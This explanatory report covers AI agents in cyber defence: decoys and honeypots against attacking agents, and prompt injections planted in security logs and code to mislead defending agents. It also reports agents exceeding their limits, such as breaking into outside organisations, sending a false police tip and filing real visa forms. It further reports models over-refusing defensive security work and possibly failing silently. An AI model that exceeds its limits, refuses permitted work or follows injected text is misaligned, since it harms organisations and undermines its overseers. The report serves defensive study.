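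Decoys do not stop an agent that can reach its goal without them. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, gave a small open model a web service with several decoys and one real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key. The model took the key and exported the protected records in six requests, without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 in each of three conditions. The model exported the records every time when the page leaked the real key, and never when the page was removed or offered a fake key. The fake key's only measured advantage over removing the page was that it exposed the attacker, which the system automatically cut off in 19 of 20 sessions.

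An organisation that knows about a leak should therefore just close it. Decoys are more useful against weaknesses nobody has found yet, provided the decoys are placed where an attacker has to look. Ghifiardi used small models and an artificial service, but compared decoys with ordinary repair, which most studies of deception do not do.

### Services that slow the intruder

A tarpit is a service that answers very slowly or never finishes answering. Any delay to the attacker gives the defender more time to contain the intrusion.

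How much time a defender can waste by answering slowly depends on how the attacking agent works. If the agent sends requests one after another, 300 answers that each arrive three seconds late delay it by 15 minutes, but an agent that sends many requests at once loses far less time. Holding a single request open forever is not much better, because every agent runs inside a harness (the tools, instructions and control loop around its model), and most harnesses limit how long a command may take. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes one harness that ends a waiting command after 30 seconds and another that, after 60 seconds, lets the model carry on while the command keeps running.

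False information can waste more of an attacker's time than a slow connection. In a Perry network inspired by the Colonial Pipeline breach, Singer and colleagues leaked a false map of the network to the attacker that had prior knowledge of the network. This slowed the attacker by 54.5% on average. Also concentrating the decoys around the industrial equipment slowed it by a factor of 3.2, but made it easier for the attacker to get into less important machines. An agent that places decoys must therefore be given its owner's security priorities, just as much as one that isolates servers.

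### Moving the attacker into a copy

A more ambitious defence diverts attackers to a copy of the target once it detects them. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested one for web applications in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts up to ten places an attacker is likely to target, and designs decoy pages and fake credentials. Ordinary software then monitors visitors and marks as an attacker any visitor that opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or sends an attack to one of the predicted places. From then on, all of that visitor's new requests go to an isolated copy of the application that holds a fake secret.

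The attackers were Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, and the researchers did not tell them what flaw to look for.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that the defence often diverted attacks that worked. This is valuable because it can protect owners from flaws they don't know about. ARTEX also told its operator that a planted secret was genuine in 30 of the 110 valid runs with deception, which include runs with a more elaborate version of the defence. Five of those reports correctly identified something else as a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so some attackers are harder to fool, although the two attackers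 also had different instructions.

The zeros are less certain because nine of the 40 defended ARTEX tasks had no valid run. The results on the tasks that ARTEX had solved without the defence are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11.6%.

The defence can fail before it has identified the attacker. Identifying ARTEX usually took five or six requests and less than half a minute. But Opus 4.8 had predicted the location of the real flaw in only 22 of 39 plans. When it missed, the defence still identified ARTEX because ARTEX tried other things first, in one case after sending 31,409 requests to a page that did not exist. An attacker that went straight to the flaw might have got through. The experiment also gave each attacker its own connection, so the software never had to work out which requests came from the same visitor. On the internet, an attacker could change its address and appear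 to be a new visitor.

Roh and colleagues did not compare diverting attackers to a copy with simply blocking them, so the copy may add little protection beyond detection alone. They also report figures for two systems that leave the route to the real flaw open. AgentTrap, which puts false entry points beside the real one, reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. For AgentSnare, which builds decoys as the attack unfolds, they report no successful exploitation on 15 tasks.

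The more elaborate version of Roh and colleagues' defence used stricter rules to identify attackers and added a language model that invented new decoys during the attack. Against ARTEX, it did not do statistically significantly better than the simpler version. The useful AI work was done before the attack and typically cost little more than $2 per application, while fixed rules decided whom to divert. An owner can therefore get most of the benefit measured here from a plan that someone has inspected before it goes live.

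There is less evidence on agents that choose the response to an alert. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) let language-model agents make that choice in the Perry testbed, and the agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. The agents could only block network traffic, so the trials don't show how well an agent would manage decoys.

### Text aimed at the attacking model

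Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Attackers use it against other people's agents, but Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used it against attackers' own agents in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*.

The defensive system Mantis offers decoys such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious flaw. Once an agent has broken in, Mantis adds instructions to the decoy's reply that a person viewing it would not see. Waiting for the break-in confirms that the visitor is hostile, and its developers found that agents were easier to redirect once they had made some progress. In its milder mode, Mantis traps the agent in pointless work and runs up its owner's computing bill. In its stronger mode, Mantis hacks back by leading the agent to give the defender control of the machine the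 agent is running on.

Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of tests against models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) extended the idea to other weaknesses of language models, such as their biases, limited memory and the way they break text into pieces. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), the techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* protected all eleven practice machines they were tested on, and most of the techniques did not need prompt injection.

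Newer models are much harder to fool with known injections. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues put a published injection on a decoy server to get attacking agents to reveal which model they were running. None of the five models they tested, including Claude Opus 5, revealed its name in 30 runs. In all 21 runs suitable for studying the agents' reasoning, the agent recognised the injection during the attack, and in 12 it concluded that the machine was a trap. One agent included a warning for other agents in its report to its operator.

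This test differed from Mantis in that the injection was well known, asked for a name instead of sabotaging anything, and appeared before the agent had broken in. The agents also sent 27 replies to the address in the injection, although these were empty or named a false model, so recognising an injection did not stop them from acting on it. A new text written for a particular model might still work, but the 95% figure is no longer reliable, and a failed injection can reveal the honeypot.

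### Getting the attacker to identify itself

*Say Shibboleth* also offers an alternative with no hidden instructions. Its honeypots require an agent to provide identifying information before it can get something useful for its task. For example, a server might release credentials only to a client that names the model it runs on and writes a short justification. In the same experiment, this approach obtained the correct model name in 14 of 15 runs.

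Across 15 models and two such honeypots, the system identified the right model in 90 to 92% of runs. It relied mainly on the declared name and used the agent's writing style when there was no usable name. Style alone identified the right model in about half the runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Other honeypots can identify the harness from how it hides passwords from the model or handles slow commands. This worked in 92% of runs with four harnesses.

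An attacker can tell its agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers did this with six models, the agents named their model correctly in only 8% of runs, down from 95%. Their writing style still identified the model in 77% of runs, because that style changed little.

Defenders who know what software an attacking agent uses can connect attacks that use the same tools and test their defences against those tools. Victims can also find out which model provider might be able to help. Knowing the software does not identify the person responsible, since thousands of people may use the same model and harness.

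### Cutting off the model or its servers

An attacking agent stops if it loses access to its model. A provider can refuse harmful requests or close the accounts behind them, which the victim cannot do. In response to the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025, Anthropic spent about ten days identifying and banning accounts. Bans can end a campaign, but a response that takes days would come too late for an organisation that loses its data within an hour.

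A model's refusal can stop an attack before it starts. Pasquini and colleagues had to leave most of the strongest proprietary models out of their experiments because the models refused to carry out the attacks. They could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme. But refusals also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not analyse its attack logs. And a provider cannot shut off an open-weight model that an attacker runs on its own machines.

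A defending agent can collect evidence about the servers that send an attacking agent orders or receive the data it steals, and report those servers to their hosting companies. The companies decide whether to take the servers down, and there is little public evidence on how quickly they respond. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept moving their control servers, so each takedown might have delayed them only briefly.

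### Attackers who expect decoys

Attack frameworks are probably easier to deceive now than they will be later. According to Help Net Security, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deception partly because the frameworks favour speed over stealth and so are likely to run into honeypots and tarpits. The experiment with the copied applications supports this, because ARTEX tried so many things that it usually exposed itself within seconds.

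A better prompt may help an attacking agent recognise honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions of an attacking agent on networks containing common open-source honeypots. Both used the same models and tools, but one version's prompt also explained the signs that give these honeypots away. Over 1,544 attack reports, correct identification rose from 19% to 97% with the explanation, and the agent mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both versions had seen nearly the same evidence, but only the one with the explanation usually recognised it as a sign of deception.

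The signs were specific to well-known honeypots, so a decoy that an organisation builds for itself should be harder to spot. Suspicion can also slow attackers down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those warned about possible deception made less progress, even when they could not tell which machines were decoys. It is unclear whether suspicion slows AI agents in the same way. Roh and colleagues had told ARTEX to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but it still reported fake secrets.

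An attacker that recognises a honeypot can tamper with it as well as avoid it. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an intruder could disable one of the three products they studied without leaving a trace in its log, and could alter the information that another presents to later visitors. The owner therefore has to update and isolate the honeypot, as with other software.

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft guidance warns that deception must change as agent frameworks change. Updating it is a promising job for a defending agent, because the work can be done away from the live network. Pasquini and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to design honeypots, had other agents attack them, asked those agents afterwards whether they had suspected a trap, and revised the designs accordingly.

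### Who else the traps catch

The value of a decoy depends on legitimate users leaving it alone, and AI agents working for those users may not. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the "leaked" key it found there instead, and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model, but companies that give agents broad access to their systems should expect similar cases. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence of an attack, and keeping the response narrow and reversible. In these tests, the block lasted only 15 minutes.

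Diverting a customer to a copy can be worse than blocking them, because they may not notice. If the online retailer's software mistook a customer for an attacker, the customer could place an order in the copy and nobody would ship it. Roh and colleagues' software never moved a diverted visitor back to the real application. It never diverted the simple program that the researchers used to imitate harmless browsing, but that program did not log in, search or upload anything.

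Identifying the right client is another problem. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's valid key within 303 milliseconds of a login to a honeypot, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But the two clients had separate addresses. In an office where many people share one internet address, the same response could cut them all off just as quickly.

Counterattacking is riskier when an intruder attacks from a machine it has taken over. Blocking that machine may inconvenience its owner, but a Mantis-style counterattack would break into another victim's computer. A decoy can show that a machine took part in an attack, but not who controls it or why the attack is happening. The agents that entered Hugging Face, for example, came from an OpenAI test.

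## How can a defending agent fail its owner?

An attacker can mislead a defending agent by controlling what it reads, just as a defender can mislead an attacking agent. An organisation that delegates its defence to an agent therefore gives intruders something new to manipulate. The agent can also fail without an intruder's help. Its model may refuse a legitimate request that resembles hacking, or the agent may pursue its task beyond the limits its owner intended.

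### Why a defender has to read hostile text

A security agent has to examine what strangers do, so it can't avoid hostile text by ignoring them, as many AI agents can. When somebody tries to log in to the online retailer's website, the server records the username they typed, the page they asked for and the name their browser gave. The visitor chooses all three, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in any of them without a password or access to the internal network.

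Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such injections work. They generated artificial security logs and added injected text to the malicious entries, with 120 of these entries for each combination of task, injection and defence. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless, and text made to look encoded failed at every task. Two less obvious injections worked much better: a forged note from a security administrator approving the entry, and a fake end of the log followed by a verdict of "benign". The table shows how often each succeeded.

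| Task | Forged note, no defence | Forged note, strongest defence | False ending, no defence | False ending, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise it | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

The strongest defence combined a warning to the model that the log's contents were untrusted with a restriction of its answers to fixed wording. It reduced the injections' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but that average includes the two injections that rarely or never worked, which a sensible attacker would not use. In the labelling task, the warning alone worked better against forged notes, reducing their success rate to 15%.

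These rates come from one small model that read artificial logs and had no tools. Newer models may resist attacks better, but Pandey and Bhujang expect agents that can search for more data or carry out responses to be easier to attack.

Hiding a whole intrusion this way is harder than it looks from the table. If every malicious entry had an independent 33% chance of passing as harmless, an intrusion that left five entries would go unnoticed only about 0.4% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a note that fools a model once may well fool it again. Still, an attacker has to fool the agent repeatedly to stay hidden, but may need to succeed only once to provoke it into doing damage.

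### Provoking a shutdown

A defending agent has permission to disconnect machines and disable accounts, and an outside attacker does not. According to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), one likely goal of an attacker is therefore to make the agent act against a harmless machine, so that the organisation causes its own outage.

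Researchers have already tricked agents that manage IT systems into compromising their own clusters of machines. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), they sent crafted requests that left misleading entries in the telemetry (the measurements and logs that systems produce about themselves), which the agents then read. Software that cleaned the telemetry blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

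Cleaning is less useful when the attacker stages a real event, such as a burst of failed logins, because the log entry is then accurate. In the earlier order-server example, an alert raised the agent's estimate of an intruder from 10% to 64%, because the alert appeared in 80% of cases with an intruder and only 5% of cases without one. If an outsider learns to set off the same alert, and it now appears in half the cases without an intruder, the correct estimate falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.45), or about 15%. An agent that still uses the old 5% will isolate the server when nobody has broken in, costing the retailer $120,000, and the outsider can repeat this the next day.

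A fixed playbook has this weakness too, but an agent can look for other evidence before it acts, and its owner can require it to. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts safety methods from self-driving cars to cyber defence, describes a hypothetical case with no attacker. An agent sees hundreds of files being renamed on an important server, takes this for ransomware and isolates the machine. Staff were actually carrying out an approved migration, and the isolation causes customers to lose a service. *SecODD* proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, restricting the agent whenever it lacks information about planned changes, and suspending its authority over that type of machine after repeated false positives.

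These remedies suit honest mistakes, but a deliberate attacker can get around some of them. Two signs are independent only if the same outsider can't produce both. If a rule suspends the agent after repeated false positives, an attacker could stage false alarms until the owner switches the agent off, then begin the real attack. The owner needs to investigate who caused the false alarms before deciding that the agent is at fault.

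Containment can also remove information an agent needs for its next decision. In the Swedish cyber-range experiment, Nyberg and colleagues found that cutting a machine off from other parts of the network stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the defending agent could no longer see anything that happened on that machine. A real organisation could avoid this by leaving one protected route open for monitoring.

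### Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Since no filter catches every injection, Koutidis and colleagues also limit what the agent can do when one gets through. Their model can't write commands and can only pick from six types of action: blocking an address, stopping a program, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script the organisation has prepared. Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and its target has the right format, builds the command from a template, and checks the result again before any machine runs it. The software also limits how many actions it processes at once and how soon it repeats the same response against the same target.

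This design prevents the worst outcome, in which text in a log becomes an arbitrary command on the company's machines. But the agent still chooses the target. If an attacker persuades the retailer's agent to block the address of the retailer's payment provider, that address has a valid format. In a live exercise with three attack sequences, the checks caught both kinds of error the model made, which were imprecise targets and drifting from the intended action. An attacker who chose a valid but harmful target would be a harder test. The owner could add a list of addresses and accounts that the agent may never act on.

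Koutidis and colleagues put a filter in front of the model to detect injections. The model alone recognised 25% of 200 hostile texts, while the filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless log line in 1,000. But they built all 200 texts from public collections of harmful requests, disguised as log entries. Only ten used a false system message, which is probably the closest to the forged notes that worked so well on GPT-4o-mini. The filter might do worse against text written to mislead a security analyst.

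The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.3 to 14 seconds on a single desktop-class computer. An investigation that needed ten calls would take over two minutes, which is acceptable for many intrusions but too slow for one that ends within five minutes. The main model never sees the entries that the filter blocks, so an attacker could keep an event out of the analysis by including an obvious injection in its entry, unless the organisation sends every blocked entry to a person.

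### Friendly Fire

An agent that looks for flaws in software may be reading code that an attacker wrote. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack called Friendly Fire. They added files to a copy of a widely used open-source library and asked a coding agent to test it for security problems. The agent mistook the added files for part of the test and ran the researchers' attack program on its own machine.

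AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports an attack that worked against Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running four models between them. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the others. In some runs, the newer Claude models noticed that the planted files didn't belong to the library or didn't match each other, but ran the program anyway.

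The attack worked because nothing in it looked like an order. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude Code had earlier stopped a cruder injection, in which the maintainer of another library told agents to delete code. This fits the results from security logs, where injections succeeded when written as plausible notes but failed as blunt orders. The difference also explains why the same family of models could recognise a well-known injection on a honeypot and still be misled by this one. The Hacker News also describes an attack in which the security firm Tenet misled coding agents 85% of the time by putting a fake bug report in an error-tracking service, and defending agents read such reports too.

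The AI Now Institute concludes that agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains". It argues that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell them apart, and that a better model therefore won't solve the problem. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people rely on its output for critical decisions. Taken literally, this advice rules out even an agent that only sorts alerts for an analyst.

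The main reply is that the damage depends on how the owner runs the agent. The attack works only if the user has switched on a mode in which the agent approves most of its own commands. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, argues that Codex's default settings block the attack. The demonstration also stopped once the program had run, without stealing credentials or reaching other machines, and The Hacker News knew of no criminal use. An attacker gains very little from an agent that reviews code on a disposable machine with no passwords and no route to the company's network.

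Milanov and Khlaaf answer that sandboxes have flaws too, including two that researchers found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. They add that asking a person to approve each command defeats the purpose of automation, and that tired reviewers approve bad commands anyway. Both points are fair, but imperfect protections are still useful. An attacker who has to fool the agent and then escape a sandbox needs two flaws instead of one.

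The reply is much stronger for agents that review code than for agents that contain intrusions. A code reviewer doesn't need access to the systems the company depends on, so it can be isolated from them. An agent that contains intrusions does need that access, so its owner can only restrict what it may do there, for instance by letting it isolate laptops but not the order server. A successful injection could then do no more than isolate some laptops, but the agent could also do less against a real intruder.

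AI Now's argument is most persuasive for critical infrastructure, where a wrong action has physical effects. Koutidis and colleagues point out that an agent there could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, and that existing standards for industrial systems already limit automatic containment to actions that operators have checked. For an ordinary company, AI Now's conclusion goes too far, because the company has to compare the agent with its alternatives, and attackers can also fool a playbook with staged alerts or a person with forged notes. The cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took a middle position in April 2026. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), they advised organisations to introduce agents in stages, monitor them rigorously and keep people in oversight.

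An owner may also struggle to notice that somebody has manipulated an agent, because the agent still uses its own account and usual tools. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 specialists. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may miss a prompt injection. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because it can still act through connected services. The owner must also revoke the agent's credentials.

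### When the model refuses to help

Developers train models to refuse requests that would help an attacker. Defenders often need to make the same requests, because they have to understand an attack to stop it. In July 2026, for example, commercial models refused to analyse attack logs for Hugging Face's responders.

The largest study of the problem, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), uses 2,390 prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It examined responses from three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate varied greatly by task.

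| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models also refused more often when a prompt contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% without them). Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%.

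When students mentioned that they were defenders or that the exercise had permission, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Students may have justified themselves more often when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers removed the mentions from the prompts while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the mentions themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the mentions draw attention to the risk, or that the models have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

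The percentages are probably too high. Software counted the refusals by searching for certain phrases, and in a sample of 200 responses it counted 50% as refusals where human judges counted 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer that described a file that way would have counted as a refusal, which could inflate the figure for malware analysis in particular. The researchers acknowledge that their rates are upper bounds. Not every request was clearly defensive, so some caution was reasonable. In the one example they print in full, a student who wants to train a team asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network.

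The models tested are also old. Leading 2026 models refused requests from responders at Hugging Face, so the problem persists, but the 43.8% figure can't be assumed to hold for a current product. An organisation can measure the rate for its own agent by running it through past incidents.

A model's refusals could cause more problems for an agent than for a person. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. This is a prediction, because they tested single questions and answers rather than agents. The software around the model can partly prevent such failures by checking whether each step has produced a result and, if it hasn't, calling a person or trying another model. The finding on log analysis is reassuring because an agent spends much of an investigation reading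 logs.

### Verified access and self-hosted models

A model cannot check a claim of authorisation in a prompt, and an attacker can type the same words. It therefore makes sense for the model to give such claims little weight, but not to become more suspicious because of them. In trusted-access programmes, the provider confirms the customer's identity outside the conversation, then relaxes the restrictions for that customer's account. Pasquini and colleagues used such a programme when testing attacking agents running on Claude Opus 5.

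In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout argues for trusted access, with verified identities, access that expires, and logs that nobody can alter. He says attackers who meet a refusal can switch to another model, while small organisations may not have that option. But a small company may also lack the staff to apply for a trusted access programme, or may not qualify. An organisation that applies during an incident will probably get its answer too late. Trusted access also makes the defence depend on the provider, which can withdraw access or suffer an outage. The provider also receives logs that may contain passwords and customer data.

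A self-hosted open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face's responders switched to, avoids these problems. No provider can block a request, although the model may still refuse, as Llama sometimes did. The organisation needs suitable hardware and people who can run the model. The models a small company can afford to host are also usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

A company that switches to a small model to avoid refusals may get an agent that is easier to manipulate, as well as worse at analysis. In the experiment by Koutidis and colleagues, a self-hosted model with 14 billion parameters recognised only 25% of hostile texts on its own. The company could add a filter, but this would slow the agent's responses.

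Most organisations that can manage it should probably have both verified access to a strong model and a tested self-hosted model. The first would handle most of the work, and the second would take over when the first refuses or becomes unavailable. A small company that can afford only one would do well to find out which tasks its commercial model refuses and write playbooks for those.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

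An agent can also cause harm when nobody has deceived it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* distinguishes an agent that an attacker exploits as a way into an organisation from an agent that behaves like an attacker. The second kind of agent crosses a limit that its owner has set, or reasonably assumes, in order to finish its task. Faithfully pursuing a badly written objective is a different failure, though the two can overlap.

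TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such cases between July and October 2026, all of which occurred during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Australia about another breach 84 days after it happened. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The article was written by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, whose own count is above 80. He doesn't explain how he separated one incident from the next, so the figure is only a rough guide.

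In three of Anthropic's cases, its models gained access to real organisations during hacking tests. In July, one of its models also sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip, which went undetected for 72 days.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case from Anthropic, which didn't involve hacking. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

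### Do offensive tests predict how defenders behave?

Most of the serious incidents happened while developers were testing how well their models could attack. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that entered Hugging Face, and the task rewarded breaking into systems. In some of the other cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation when the models were connected to the internet. A defending agent normally has its safeguards switched on, a task that doesn't reward intrusion, and accurate information about its environment.

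The counts also can't be turned into a rate, because the published totals don't include the number of test runs. Thirty or 80 incidents would be alarming in 1,000 runs but much less so in ten million. The counts may also miss incidents outside testing, because a company may never notice that its own agent has exceeded its limits, whereas developers watch their tests closely.

The way the incidents began does carry over. An agent met an obstacle, looked for another route and took one that its owner hadn't meant to leave open. The visa case matters most, since nobody had asked for an attack or weakened the model for one. A defending agent meets obstacles constantly. If it can't read a server's logs because it lacks permission, it might use an administrator's password it found in a file. If it can't disable a suspicious account, it might shut down the server that handles every login. If it traces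 the intruder to a rented machine elsewhere, it might try to enter that machine, which would be hacking back.

A defending agent also needs much less skill to do unauthorised things than the models tested at OpenAI, because it already has credentials for many of its owner's systems. Those models had to find flaws to get out of their environment. The incidents are a good reason to prepare for this failure, but they are not enough to estimate reliably how often it would occur.

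The best available remedy is to enforce limits with technology rather than instructions. The Forescout manager writes in TechRadar that in the incidents caused by configuration errors, the technology enforced different boundaries from those in the instructions. An agent whose account can't open connections to the internet can't enter an attacker's server, even if it decides to.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA set out this approach in more detail in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

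Under the practices, according to the National Law Review, organisations should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them. Each agent should have only the access it needs and a short list of permitted network connections. The organisation should plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundaries, as defenders do to catch intruders. If something goes wrong, it should automatically stop the agent, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials the agent used and rebuild the affected systems. Before restarting, it should replay the incident to check that the improved controls would have caught it. People should also verify the key facts with help from a model of a different family, since a related model might share the same blind spots.

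The agencies want agents to have no way of interfering with the systems that monitor them. This is awkward for a security agent, whose job may require it to adjust monitoring software and search or copy logs. The owner can solve this by sending a second copy of the records to a place the agent can't reach. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive similarly advises owners to use the logs of the systems the agent acts on, and to treat the agent's account of its own behaviour as a claim to check.

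He notes that companies typically keep those logs for 90 days. The false police tip and the Australian notification came within that period, at 72 and 84 days, but Google's confirmation came after about four months. A victim who learned of the breach only then would have no logs left to show what the agent had done.

### What counts as a control incident

In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. Those measures may define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, and the policies can be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action, so actions caused by a prompt injection are not control incidents.

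The definition separates events that may look identical to the retailer, as these invented cases show.

| What happens | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| Injected text tells the agent to switch off the order server, and it does | No, because an adversary directed it |
| Staged alerts lead the agent to isolate the order server, which it has authority to do | Probably not, because it crossed no limit |
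| The model refuses to analyse malware | No, because the agent took no action |
| The agent uses an administrator's password it found in order to read logs it was denied | Yes, if the action is significant |

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, as the National Law Review explains, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the harm. The distinction is useful because the two call for different repairs. After an injection, the owner has to change what the agent reads and how it handles untrusted text, whereas after a control incident the owner has to close the route the agent used, and the developer may have to change the model. Counting the two together would also make it harder to tell whether models are getting better at respecting limits.

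However, the category covers only part of the danger to an organisation that uses an agent. The Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar that the definition excludes injected agents and backdoored ones (secretly modified to misbehave), and that the practices neglect the companies affected. His firm sells incident response, so he has an interest in wider duties, but the retailer loses the same sales whether an injection or the agent's own decision switched off its server. In the first hours, the retailer may not know which happened. In either case, it should stop the agent, preserve the records and revoke the credentials, then classify the incident afterwards.

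Some cases may stay unclear even then. In Friendly Fire, an attacker's text led the agent to run the program, so the definition excludes this case. But some of the models had noticed that the files didn't match and continued anyway, which suggests that their judgement was also at fault. An organisation that recorded only the injection might never investigate that judgement.

NIST is working on broader guidance. It may divide its main incident guide into one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The second part could cover an agent that isolates a healthy server because it misread the evidence, or one that stops work because its model refuses to continue. Until that guidance is published, a company that reports only control incidents to its board could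 have an agent that takes its shop offline every week in response to staged alerts, without the board being told.

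## Which actions may an agent take without asking?

Attackers can manipulate a defending agent, and the agent can also overstep its instructions on its own. But an agent that asks about everything responds no faster than the person who answers. An owner who wants faster responses has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate. Slankamenac told IT-Online that automation should depend on an action's consequences. He would give an agent less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the organisation, or change who has access to what, and he would prohibit some actions entirely.

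### From blocking a domain to shutting down production

The online retailer from the earlier examples might sort its agent's actions like this.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Reach | Effect on critical services | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and copy logs | Nothing to undo | None | None | Act |
| Block a domain known for malware | Minutes | Anyone who uses the domain | Usually none | Act |
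| Isolate one laptop | Minutes | One employee | Usually none | Act, then tell a person |
| Disable an administrator | Minutes, if another administrator can log in | Every system the account manages | May delay repairs | Ask |
| Shut down a production system | Hours | All customers | Severe | Ask |
| Delete backups | Impossible | The whole company | Severe in a later attack | Never |

The last column is a judgement about one company, though others set similar limits. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an assistant called CyberAlly, which isolated individual machines automatically, while humans supervised critical responses. Analysts verified all its suggestions at first, and its authority grew later.

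An action's place on the scale can change with its target. The domain may belong to the firm that handles the retailer's card payments, and the laptop may control a conveyor belt in the warehouse. The agent can take this into account only if the inventory records it. Undoing an action also doesn't always undo its effects. Someone can restart the order server, but that won't recover sales to customers who bought elsewhere in the meantime.

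The effect of an action can also depend on what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose the retailer has two administrators. Disabling one's account is easy to reverse, because the other can log in and restore it. If the agent then disables the other account too, both administrators are locked out, even though the two commands differ only in the account name.

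*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to apply such a scale. Software first rejects any action on a forbidden list, then approves any on a permitted list, and sends the rest to a person. Checking the forbidden list first keeps a broad permission from letting a forbidden action through. The software blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, but very fine categories need continual maintenance.

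### When does acting first pay?

A simple rule shows how confident an agent should be before it acts without approval. It is an illustration, and all the figures are invented. Let

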